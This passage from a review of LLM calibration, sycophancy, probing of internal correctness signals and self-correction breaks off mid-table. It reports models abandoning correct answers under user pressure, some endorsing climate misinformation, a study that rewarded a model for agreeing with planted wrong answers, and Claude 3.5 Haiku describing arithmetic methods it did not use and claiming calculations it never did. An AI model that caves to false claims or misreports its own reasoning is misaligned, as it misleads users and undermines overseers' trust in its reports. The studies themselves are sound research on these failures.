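Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it before asking for a confidence score. This improves calibration without retraining. It is less clear whether it provides a better check on correctness, because lowering all of an overconfident model's scores reduces its ECE even if the scores rank answers no better. In the researchers' plots, the scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped. More encouragingly, some wrong answers got almost no confidence when presented as the user's but up to 60% when presented as the model's own. In those cases, the model had some information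 about the error, but presenting the answer as its own kept that information from affecting the score.

The experiment compares labels within finished models, so it can't show which stage of training created the bias. It could have come from preference tuning or from training the model to imitate example conversations, in which the assistant's answers are presumably nearly always good.

### Giving way when users disagree

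Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were less confident in answers that came from the user, the opposite of what we would expect if models simply deferred to users. But a user who offers an answer and asks for an opinion puts less pressure on the model than one who objects to its answer.

Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes such a test by UNESCO and University College London. Researchers took climate questions that 15 models had answered correctly and challenged the answers, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and some went as far as endorsing the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first sign of disagreement. (That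 is a share of the changed answers, so it doesn't measure how many correct answers survived.)

Changing an answer in response to fabricated evidence can be reasonable, because the model may be unable to tell that the evidence is false. But "I don't think that is right" gives almost no information about carbon dioxide, so a model whose confidence governed its replies would usually have kept a well-established answer after that objection.

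A model shouldn't refuse to change its answers either, but it should abandon wrong answers more often than right ones when a user objects. Suppose a model has given 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user objects to all of them. If it gives way 30% of the time whether or not the answer is right, it abandons 24 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and the user can't use its reaction to tell which answers are wrong. If it gives way on 10% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, it abandons 8 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and its reaction is a fairly good sign of which answers to distrust.

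The University of Arizona's *Study* reports some evidence of this kind of difference. Researchers tested seven older models in long conversations with repeated false statements and increasingly argumentative prompts. All seven were more susceptible to misinformation on obscure topics, as expected if a model is harder to sway on what it has learned well. Four of them, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected all their errors when given a second chance. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm repeated falsehoods, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely.

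Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, so the answer a user got depended on when the conversation stopped. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable model, but mostly because it tended to reply sarcastically, and the researchers could not interpret those replies reliably. Its ranking is therefore weak evidence that it was actually persuaded.

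Tests of finished chatbots can't by themselves show that preference tuning makes models lose confidence in correct answers when users object. It is a plausible cause, because the commercial models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment often chose flattering answers. But Ravfogel and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B, a model with no preference tuning, assigned correct answers much less probability after two false sentences. A conversation full of a user's false claims might have the same effect. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to put the same objections to one model before and after preference tuning, with the rest of its training unchanged.

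In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether rewarding agreement harms calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with 750 steps of reinforcement learning. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. It could also earn up to 0.5 for words expressing certainty. As a control, Sahoo trained a second copy to imitate correct answers to 3,000 trivia questions. All the versions were then tested on 1,000 MMLU questions.

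| Version of Qwen3-8B | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.097 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct trivia answers | 0.099 | 53.9% |
| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 0.103 | 54.9% |

Despite the paper's title, calibration did not collapse, and the differences in expected calibration error (ECE) are tiny. If the training had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large from the original model about 38% of the time, and from the control about 41% of the time.

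Sahoo suggests that the training was too weak. Before training, the model had already corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo calls this starting version a base model but attributes its resistance to instruction tuning, so it had probably already gone through post-training. If so, the experiment would provide little evidence about how calibration changes from a true base model. The test questions also contained no planted answers, so they could miss the effect if the model learned to agree with users who state an opinion but kept its usual confidence when nobody does.

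Sahoo also fitted a correction to each version's probabilities on 200 of the questions and tested it on the other 800. The ECE fell to 0.042 for the version trained to agree, 0.037 for the control and 0.060 for the original. Sahoo emphasises that the version trained to agree did worse than the control, but it also did better than the original, which is hard to reconcile with lasting damage from the sycophantic reward.

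### Rewards that reduce falsehoods and encourage abstention

Post-training also makes models more truthful in some ways. Kalai and colleagues accept that it reduces common misconceptions. Preference tuning should help with these because many judges can recognise a popular myth, and the reward gap then favours the truth. In the Great Wall example, a gap of 4 in favour of "invisible" and a β of 1 would raise the probability of the true answer from 20% to 93%.

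Developers can also reduce a reward model's biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues made extra training pairs in which they labelled the version with the exaggerated feature as worse, then trained the reward models further on them. Disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between how often the models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models did about as well as before on a general benchmark. The improvement is modest, but it shows that at least some of the bias comes from the choice of training data and is not an unavoidable result of learning from preferences.

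Preference tuning can teach a model to abstain by the same mechanism that makes it bluff. Suppose judges prefer "I don't know" to an invented answer, the reward model gives every abstention a bonus of 1 over an answer, and β is again 0.5.

| Chance of abstaining before tuning | Chance of abstaining after tuning |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 40% | 83% |

A uniform bonus for abstaining amplifies whatever tendency the model already has. If the model was more inclined to abstain on questions it would get wrong, it will now withhold many more wrong answers but relatively few additional right ones. If its abstentions were unrelated to its knowledge, it will withhold right and wrong answers alike. GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA mostly replaced wrong answers, which is closer to the first case, but this doesn't show which stage of training was responsible.

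A more selective reward would favour abstention only when the model's answer would be wrong. Judges can't give this reward based on the question alone, because models can differ in which questions they answer correctly. They would have to compare "I don't know" with the answer this model would otherwise give, and know whether that answer is right.

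## What happens inside a model when it judges an answer

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model can contain information about an error even when its reply doesn't include that information. Researchers can look for such information directly in the calculations a model does between reading a question and choosing the next token.

### Layers, probes and activation patching

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. For every token, it holds a list of numbers called activations, and each layer reads these lists and adds to their values. Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small model, has 28 layers and 1,536 numbers per token. Components called attention heads carry information only from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the list at the final token determines the probability of each possible next token.

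A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from these activations. To build one for correctness, researchers collect the activations *h* from many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and choose weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

fits the labels as well as possible. They then test the probe on answers that played no part in the fitting. Some researchers use a small neural network instead of this weighted sum.

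A high probe score shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses it.

The score may also come from something trivial in the text. If wrong answers tend to be longer, a probe can do well by detecting length. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best anyone could predict from the full input:

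$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

With a ceiling of 0.8, a score of 0.6 recovers 71% of the available range if the floor is 0.1, but only 20% if the floor is 0.55.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Suppose a model calls one solution "invalid" and another "valid". Researchers run the model on the first solution and save its activations. They then run it on the second, replacing one component's activations with those saved from the first run. If the verdict moves towards "invalid", that component influences the verdict.

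### Checking a sum without working it out

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, applied both methods to very simple word problems. In a typical one, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The worked solution gives the equation 5 + 8 = 13 and the conclusion that Jane has 13 apples. The prompt ends with "The above reasoning is", and the model must complete the sentence with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". The researchers put a wrong number in the equation, in the conclusion, or in both.

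The table gives the share of pairs in which a model judged both the faulty solution and its correct counterpart properly.

| Model | Only the equation wrong | Only the conclusion wrong | Same wrong number in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 59% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 86% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 90% | 89% | 41% |

Guessing each verdict at random would get 25% of the pairs right. Qwen-2.5-1.5B fell below that in the last column because it called most of the faulty solutions valid. Yet all four models gave the correct sum every time they had to complete the equation themselves.

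The models relied heavily on what the researchers call consistency heads, which are attention heads that compare the digits in the conclusion with the digits in the equation. When a solution reads "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples", the two 16s match and the comparison doesn't involve the 5 or the 8, so these heads respond much as they would to a correct solution.

To confirm that the heads affect the verdict, Bertolazzi and colleagues took a solution with 16 in both places and patched in the heads' attention patterns from a solution where only the equation was wrong, amplified about threefold. Patching at most six heads this way made each of the four models much better at catching the repeated error.

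The order of the layers helps explain why the models didn't compare the 16 with their own correct sum, 13. The models compare the digits in the middle layers, but in Qwen-2.5-1.5B a probe could read the correct sum only from higher layers. An attention head in layer 12 can use only what the layers below it have produced, so it can't use a 13 computed in a higher layer. The model then gives its verdict without repeating the comparison.

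To add the missing connection, the researchers then took Qwen-2.5-1.5B's activations from layer 22 at the first digit of the equation's result and added them to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on the doubled errors rose by around 81%, presumably percentage points, since it started at about 12%. Accuracy on errors in the equation alone did not fall markedly. The two other small models from the Qwen and Phi families also improved a great deal, while Llama-3.2-3B gained less.

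So the model had the number it needed, but too late to use it. Phi-3-Mini also fits this explanation. It was the best of the four models at catching doubled errors, and probes could read the correct sum from its middle layers better than from those of most of the others.

If a model writes out a fresh calculation, this should have a similar effect to the researchers' intervention, because the new result becomes a token that even the lowest layer can use. The prompts in this experiment required an immediate verdict, so the models couldn't do this.

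### What a model reports about its own arithmetic

It is not safe to rely on a model's own account of how it reached an answer instead of examining its internal activity. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features, which are patterns of activation that researchers can interpret, estimates the rough size of the sum. Another computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95.

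When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which wasn't the method it had used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training.

In a worse case from the same research, the model was asked for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily work out. Its output sometimes included an answer and a claim to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. A sentence such as "I have double-checked this" is therefore weak evidence that any checking took place, though people can still check a written calculation if they can follow it.

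### Familiar names and the decision to answer

Anthropic found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that controls whether the model answers a factual question. In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, which leads the model to decline. If the question concerns a familiar subject, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers. If it concerns an unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model replies that it can't tell which sport he plays.

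To test this, the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, and the model said that he played chess.

The circuit can also misfire on its own. A name may be familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model doesn't have the fact it needs. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. It declined to name a paper when asked about a less well-known researcher.

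This circuit meets one requirement of an internal check, since it changes what the model says. But it responds to the subject of the question rather than to the answer, which the model hasn't yet written. P(IK), the prediction that Kadavath and colleagues trained models to make before answering, is similar in this way. The circuit should work worst on obscure questions about famous people, because it responds to the familiar name even when the fact is unfamiliar.

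The circuit is also relevant to whether models invent answers because training rewards guessing or because they can't tell what they don't know. Without the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Fine-tuning had evidently taught it to decline to answer in a chat, as Kalai and colleagues would hope. In the Karpathy case, the model invented a paper despite this training, apparently because its familiarity signal was wrong. Better incentives alone would not correct that signal.

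Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The interventions also had to be strong, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the circuit is probably one influence among several.

### A signal stored just after the answer

A check on the answer itself has to run after the model has produced it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for such a check in Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model, using 7,227 trivia questions.

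The model first gave a short answer without reasoning and chose one of ten phrases to describe its confidence. The researchers then showed it the question and its answer again and asked whether the answer was correct, allowing only "Y" or "N" as a reply. Finally, they asked what it believed the correct answer was. The model always gave its most probable reply, so random sampling couldn't cause a difference between its first and final answers.

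Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second, which cut errors by about 15%. Between the two attempts, the model judged its answers much too leniently, endorsing 98% of the right ones but also 68% of the wrong ones.

| Verdict | Right answers | Wrong answers | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | 740 | 167 | 82% |
| Rejected | 15 | 78 | 16% |

The model gets 75.5% of such questions right, and about 82% of the answers it endorses are correct, so a user who already knows the first figure learns little from an endorsement. A rejection is a good reason to distrust an answer, but the model rejected fewer than one in ten answers and failed to reject more than two-thirds of its wrong ones.

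Most of the answers the model later changed were ones it had rejected. Among wrong answers, it changed 97% of those it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. Only about a third of these changes produced the right answer.

Some of the improvement may have come from the format. The first answers were typically one to three tokens long, because the instructions ruled out reasoning. The second answers were often longer and contained reasoning, which could have helped the model whether or not it had detected an error.

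Kumaran and colleagues asked whether a model's verdict on its answer simply repeats the token probabilities that selected the answer, or comes from a separate evaluation of the finished answer. Similarly, a person who fails to recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. The evidence favours some separation. Among wrong answers, the token probabilities predicted which ones the model would endorse no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48, while the confidence the model had stated earlier reached 0.74.

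The researchers found a signal of this evaluation in the activations at the line break immediately after the answer, before the request to verify it. In a transformer, later tokens cannot affect the activations at earlier ones, so the model must have formed the signal before it reached the request. A probe at layer 30 predicted the later verdict with an AUROC of 0.99 across all answers and 0.96 among wrong ones. The best combination of measures of the model's visible behaviour reached 0.91 and 0.72, respectively.

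These scores are very high, but they measure how well the probe predicts the model's verdict, not whether the answer is correct. Even a perfect prediction of the verdict would miss the 68% of errors that the model endorses. The plain "Y" or "N" has an AUROC of only 0.65 for detecting correct answers, though a graded verdict would presumably do better. The token probabilities of the first answer scored 0.76 and the stated confidence 0.74, so a partly separate evaluation is not necessarily more accurate.

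Patching showed that the signal at the line break can influence the verdict. The researchers first scrambled the answer in the verification prompt, which almost eliminated the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break in layer 30 recovered about 74% of that ability. Restoring them at two later positions recovered none of it, although probes could read the verdict there as well. The model apparently doesn't use the information at those positions.

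The model seems to keep overlapping copies of the signal at the line break and at the last token of the answer. Erasing the activations at the line break hardly changed the model's verdicts. Erasing them at the answer's last token did serious damage, and erasing both did more damage in some middle layers than erasing the answer token alone.

Kumaran and colleagues also report that the signal encodes whether the model can correct an error. Among the 856 wrong answers that the model changed, a probe predicted which changes would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.61. This is weak, but the model's visible behaviour predicted success no better than chance. The AUROC was higher in other settings, including 0.77 when the researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model.

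### Whether truth probes work on new topics

Gemma's own judgment is a poor test of whether an answer is true, but its activations might still contain a better one. Many researchers have therefore trained probes to predict whether an answer is true, rather than whether the model judges it true. A check should work on unfamiliar questions, so a probe that works only on the kind of question used to train it would not qualify.

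Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report some of the best results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained a separate probe on Llama-3.3-70B for each of five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and descriptions of ethical behaviour. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four.

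The same probes nearly failed, at about 0.55, on what the researchers call sycophantic lying, where the model gave one answer when asked directly but changed it after a user who claimed expertise preferred another. Some of these changes may be persuasion rather than lying, since an expert's opinion is evidence. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so the activations did contain a shared signal that the probes trained on ordinary facts had not detected.

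Post-training appears to make this worse. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

Ying and colleagues also changed the activations to test how this information affects the model's answers. Pushing them along a direction specific to one kind of truth increased the model's confidence in correct answers relative to wrong ones, while pushing them along the general direction slightly decreased it. The general direction, which transfers best, may therefore have little influence on the model's output.

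Results are weaker when a probe judges a model's own answers instead of prepared statements. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes on answers to TriviaQA and tested them on two other sets of questions, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They suspected that ordinary probes learn shortcuts such as the length of an answer, so they made two copies of each answer, added "True" to one and "False" to the other, and trained the probe to detect whether the added word was correct. Length alone can't help the probe, because it is the same in both copies.

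| Test questions | AUROC, probes trained with added words | AUROC, ordinary probes |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used in training) | 0.69–0.76 | 0.62–0.77 |
| HaluEval | 0.68–0.74 | 0.61–0.69 |
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 0.57–0.68 | 0.54–0.64 |

The new probes did better in five of the six tests on unfamiliar questions, but the improvement was modest, and on obscure subjects one probe was only slightly better than chance. The method also doesn't fully rule out shortcuts. If wrong answers tend to be longer, a probe can learn that "True" after a short answer and "False" after a long one are usually correct. The better results on unfamiliar questions suggest that the probes learned more than this.

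Truth probes can also respond to a surface match, as the consistency heads do. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes were almost perfect from layer 4. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes in layers 4 to 10 got nearly every one backwards. They had presumably learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

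Poulis and colleagues found that correctness became readable much later for arithmetic than for simple facts, which agrees with the sum also appearing late in the apple problems. Transfer was also significantly worse when judging a statement took several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany.

### Finding the step where reasoning failed

Models that write out long chains of thought provide more text to inspect, and a useful check would detect where the reasoning went wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using hard mathematics problems and two Qwen3 thinking models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

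To locate a failure, researchers restarted the model from many points in each failed attempt and counted how often it reached the right answer. Some problems were too hard for the model from the start. In other attempts, the model could still succeed until one particular step, after which it almost never recovered. In a smaller group, the model could still have succeeded on another try, even at the end.

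A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using only eleven simple features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the text mentioned verifying or going back, scored 0.78 and 0.77. Garg recommends this kind of baseline, and here it matches most of the probe's apparent success. The probe's lead was smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had decided in advance to require.

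The probe also missed most of the failures that a check should catch. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it gave at least a 50% chance of success to 81% of the attempts that a single step had ruined, and to 47% of those that could still have succeeded. It could still be well calibrated because most attempts in the data were right.

Finding the fatal step was harder still. The failures tended to come about 70% to 75% of the way through, so Subhnil and colleagues compared the probes with a rule that always picks the step at a fixed fraction of the attempt. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained specifically to find the step didn't beat this rule in any of ten training runs. But the average of five such probes beat it in one of two versions, so the activations may contain some information about the step. The labels were also noisy, because the researchers restarted each attempt only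 4 to 16 times from each point.

### From small and older models to current ones

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, so the exact percentages are unlikely to hold for current models. A model that solves hard mathematics problems would probably catch "5 + 8 = 16", especially if it reasons before judging the answer. But skill at calculation doesn't guarantee this, since the four small models tested on the apple problems could also do every sum they failed to check.

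In larger transformers too, no layer can use a result that only a higher layer has produced in the same pass. A larger model may compute the sum of two small numbers early enough for a check to use it, but the same problem could arise with a calculation that takes more layers. A chain of thought can get around this limit if the model redoes the calculation, but not if it only compares its conclusion with what it has already written.

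We have better reason to expect the signal after the answer in other models, because Kumaran and colleagues found it in two families and at two sizes, though this doesn't show whether the signal has become more accurate. Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern of transfer failures in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, so these failures are not confined to tiny models. None of these experiments followed one family up to the size of today's leading models. Outsiders can't run them on most leading models, because probes and patching require activations that the developers don't release.

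## Whether models can find and correct their own mistakes

Anyone can ask a model to check its answer and fix any mistakes, even without access to its activations. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no new information from outside, such as a test result or a hint. The model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the error, and replace it with something correct. It may succeed at one step and fail at another, so its accuracy after revising doesn't by itself show which steps succeeded or failed.

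### Early experiments on revision without feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) began by asking why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the right one in the first place. They had models answer a question, review the answer and write feedback on it, then answer again with the feedback in view. The tests included school mathematics (GSM8K) and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning.

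| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions | Up to two revisions, stopping once the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Revision lowered accuracy in every row. The last column shows why earlier researchers had reported large gains. They checked each answer against the answer key and stopped revising once it was right, so revision could fix wrong answers with no risk of changing right ones.

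Under that rule, even random guessing raises accuracy. A CommonSenseQA question has five options. If the first answer is wrong, two different random picks from the other four will include the right one half the time. A model that starts at 75.8% would therefore reach 87.9% without checking anything, and GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%.

Huang and colleagues found two other sources of inflated results. Some methods use many more responses than the baseline. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers to GSM8K, they reached 83.0% with nine responses, but a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Other methods start from a poor prompt and put the full instructions only in the request to revise. On one writing task, revision had appeared to raise the score from 44.0 to 67.0. With better instructions in the initial prompt, the first response scored 81.8, and revision lowered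 the score to 75.1.

### Repair once someone has located the error

These results leave open whether the models failed to find their errors or failed to fix them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle by PaLM 2, a Google model, and marked the first wrong step, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of the five models they tested, correctly named that step or reported that there was none for only 53% of the solutions. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the errors were.

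The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the location of the mistake. It discarded the marked step, wrote a different one and continued from there. On puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, this fixed 44% of the wrong solutions. Restarting from a random step fixed 20%, so a good part of the benefit came from trying again. On arithmetic, knowing the location fixed only 18%. The location clearly helped, but the title's claim that models "can correct them" is somewhat overstated.

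The repair also spoiled 3 of the 45 shuffled-object solutions that had originally reached the right answer. Tyen and colleagues calculate that the same rates would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of about 87%. The three spoiled solutions had reached the right answer despite a wrong step, and a model that is right 99% of the time would presumably produce fewer of those, so its accuracy would probably fall less than predicted. Even so, revising is riskier for a model with few errors to fix.

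A model can also fix an error that it hasn't noticed. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1% of them when asked to revise. Repeated rounds of reflection raised the correction rate to 60.8%, because each round amounted to solving the problem again. The rate fell from 29.1% to 12.8% when the model was also given its own guess about where the error was. These figures are shares of wrong answers, so they don't count right answers that the model changed to wrong ones.

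### Stated confidence at the step where reasoning fails

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) summarises a 2024 review in which Kamoi and colleagues concluded that self-correction succeeds mainly when reliable outside feedback is available. They identified producing feedback, which depends on detecting the error, as the bottleneck. Theron's experiment tests whether models detect errors while they are still writing.

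Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters made 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems. After every step, they had to state, as percentages, their confidence in that step and their confidence that everything so far was right. Theron kept only problems that a model solved in some attempts but not in others, so that the errors came from problems the model was able to solve. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, compared each attempt with a reference solution and located the first wrong step. Theron checked 30 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 28. This left 2,017 solutions with a known first error.

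| Model | Errors | Average confidence in the wrong step | Errors with a drop of 10 points or more in overall confidence | AUROC of overall confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 489 | 95.3% | 1.6% | 0.537 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 701 | 97.6% | 8.7% | 0.561 |
| Mistral-7B | 761 | 99.3% | 0.8% | 0.525 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 66 | 99.9% | 0% | 0.500 |

The AUROC compares only steps at the same position in a solution, because later steps are more likely to come after an error. Without this restriction, a rule that only counts steps scores between 0.69 and 0.74, well above the score for any model's stated confidence.

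The models' overall confidence also didn't fall enough as uncertainty accumulated over the steps. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right when the earlier steps are right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. At the wrong step, Qwen's overall confidence was about 9 points higher than its confidence in the individual steps implied.

Theron then tested whether the models would act on doubt he supplied. He cut each solution off just after the wrong step, filled in both confidence percentages himself, and let the model continue. Writing 10% instead of 95% raised the share of solutions that ended correctly by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. When he added an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever overall confidence fell below 50%, at most 38.5% of solutions ended correctly.

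With the ordinary instructions, expressing doubt by writing "10%" after a correct step lowered the share of solutions that ended correctly by 3.5 to 18.1 percentage points. With the instruction to re-examine, Llama's share fell by 22.8 points.

Theron doesn't claim that these results extend to much larger models or to reasoning models. The results also concern written percentages, which may leave out information that a model holds internally, such as the signal that Kumaran and colleagues found just after an answer.

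### How accurate an error detector must be

Suppose a monitor flags a step and someone responds by inserting doubt. Let *G* be the average gain when the flagged step really is wrong, *C* the average cost when it is sound, and π the share of flags that are correct. The expected change per flag is

$$\pi G-(1-\pi)C$$

which is positive only if

$$\pi>\frac{C}{G+C}$$

Theron's measurements give a different threshold for each model.

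| Model | Gain on errors, in points | Cost on sound steps, in points | Share of flags that must be right | The same share with the instruction to re-examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 | 3.5 | 36% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 22.5 | 18.1 | 45% | 21% |

The Phi-4 figures rest on only 25 wrong solutions and 18 sound ones, so they are rough.

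To illustrate the threshold, suppose that 100 of 1,000 unfinished Llama solutions have just gone wrong. A detector catches 80 of the errors and wrongly flags 180 (20%) of the 900 sound solutions. Acting on its flags would rescue about 8 solutions and ruin about 23. To break even while catching 80% of the errors, the detector could flag no more than 7% of the sound solutions. If only 10 of the 1,000 had gone wrong, the limit would be about 0.6%. A model that makes fewer errors therefore needs a much more selective detector, even if inserted doubt affects both models in the same way.

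Llama's stated confidence falls far short of this. It dropped by 10 points or more at 8.7% of the errors and at 4.1% of comparable sound steps. In the first group of 1,000, those drops would flag about 9 errors and 37 sound solutions, so only about 19% of the flags would be right, compared with the 56% Llama needs.

False alarms also accumulate when the monitor checks every step. If it wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, a solution whose first five steps are correct has only a 77% chance of getting through them without interruption.

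### When a model's verdict on its finished answer is informative

Asking a model about its answer afterwards might reveal more than a confidence percentage it writes as part of the answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested overlooked errors in their own output that they could catch when the same errors appeared to come from elsewhere. This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in answers labelled as their own. *Self-Correction Bench* also found that adding a word such as "But" or "However" after an error could prompt a correction, so the models missed at least some errors because they hadn't started checking.

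In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) asked when having a model judge its own answer is worth the extra step. He had five small open models choose an answer, then measured P(True), the probability each model assigned to its choice being correct. He compared this with a signal based on the average log-probability of the tokens in the chosen answer, which requires no second question.

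On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the verdict was far better for Qwen2.5-7B, with an AUROC of 0.886 against 0.555. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, the same model's verdict scored only 0.667 against 0.593. TinyLlama's verdict scored 0.363 on TruthfulQA, which means it tended to rate wrong answers above right ones, perhaps because the same misconceptions shaped both the answers and the verdicts. Scores also varied with the wording of the verification prompt. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.548 with one version and 0.620 with another.

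The gain on ARC-Challenge may look larger than it is because the signal it was compared against was barely better than chance. Phalod found that summing log-probabilities instead of averaging them often gave a stronger signal, so a second question is worth asking in fewer cases.

### Format repairs that look like corrections

Most automatic tests use a program to extract the final answer from a model's text. If the model reaches its length limit before giving the answer, or gives it in an unexpected form, the program marks the response wrong. A revision that only states the same answer properly then counts as a correction.

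In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) measured the change in accuracy on questions where the program could read both the first and revised answers. They attributed the rest of the change to answers that became readable or unreadable.

| Model and test | Total change, in points | Change where both answers were readable | Change due to readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 |
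| Qwen3.5-4B, MATH | +8.5 | +0.5 | +8.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, ARC-Challenge | −2.3 | −5.3 | +3.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, MMLU | +17.5 | 0 | +17.5 |

The largest gains from revision came almost entirely from format. Format problems can also make revision look harmful. Revision appeared to lower Qwen3.5-4B's GSM8K score by 6.8 points when the prompts often left the revised answer cut off, but raised it by 1.0 point with repaired prompts.

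A model whose first answer was unreadable may not have already found the right one. To test this, the researchers kept the text of both attempts and forced the model to add a final answer in a valid format. The apparent gain for Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU then fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, rather than to 0.7. Some of the remaining gain may be real correction, or the forced ending may have helped the model reach an answer. The small gain on trivia was one of the few clear cases in which a second attempt improved the answers themselves.

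### Backtracking in reasoning models

Models that write a long chain of thought often interrupt it with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave several of these models Tyen and colleagues' test, in which a model must locate the first wrong step.

| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B, not trained to think first | Qwen3-30B, trained to think first | o3 |
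|---|---|---|---|---|
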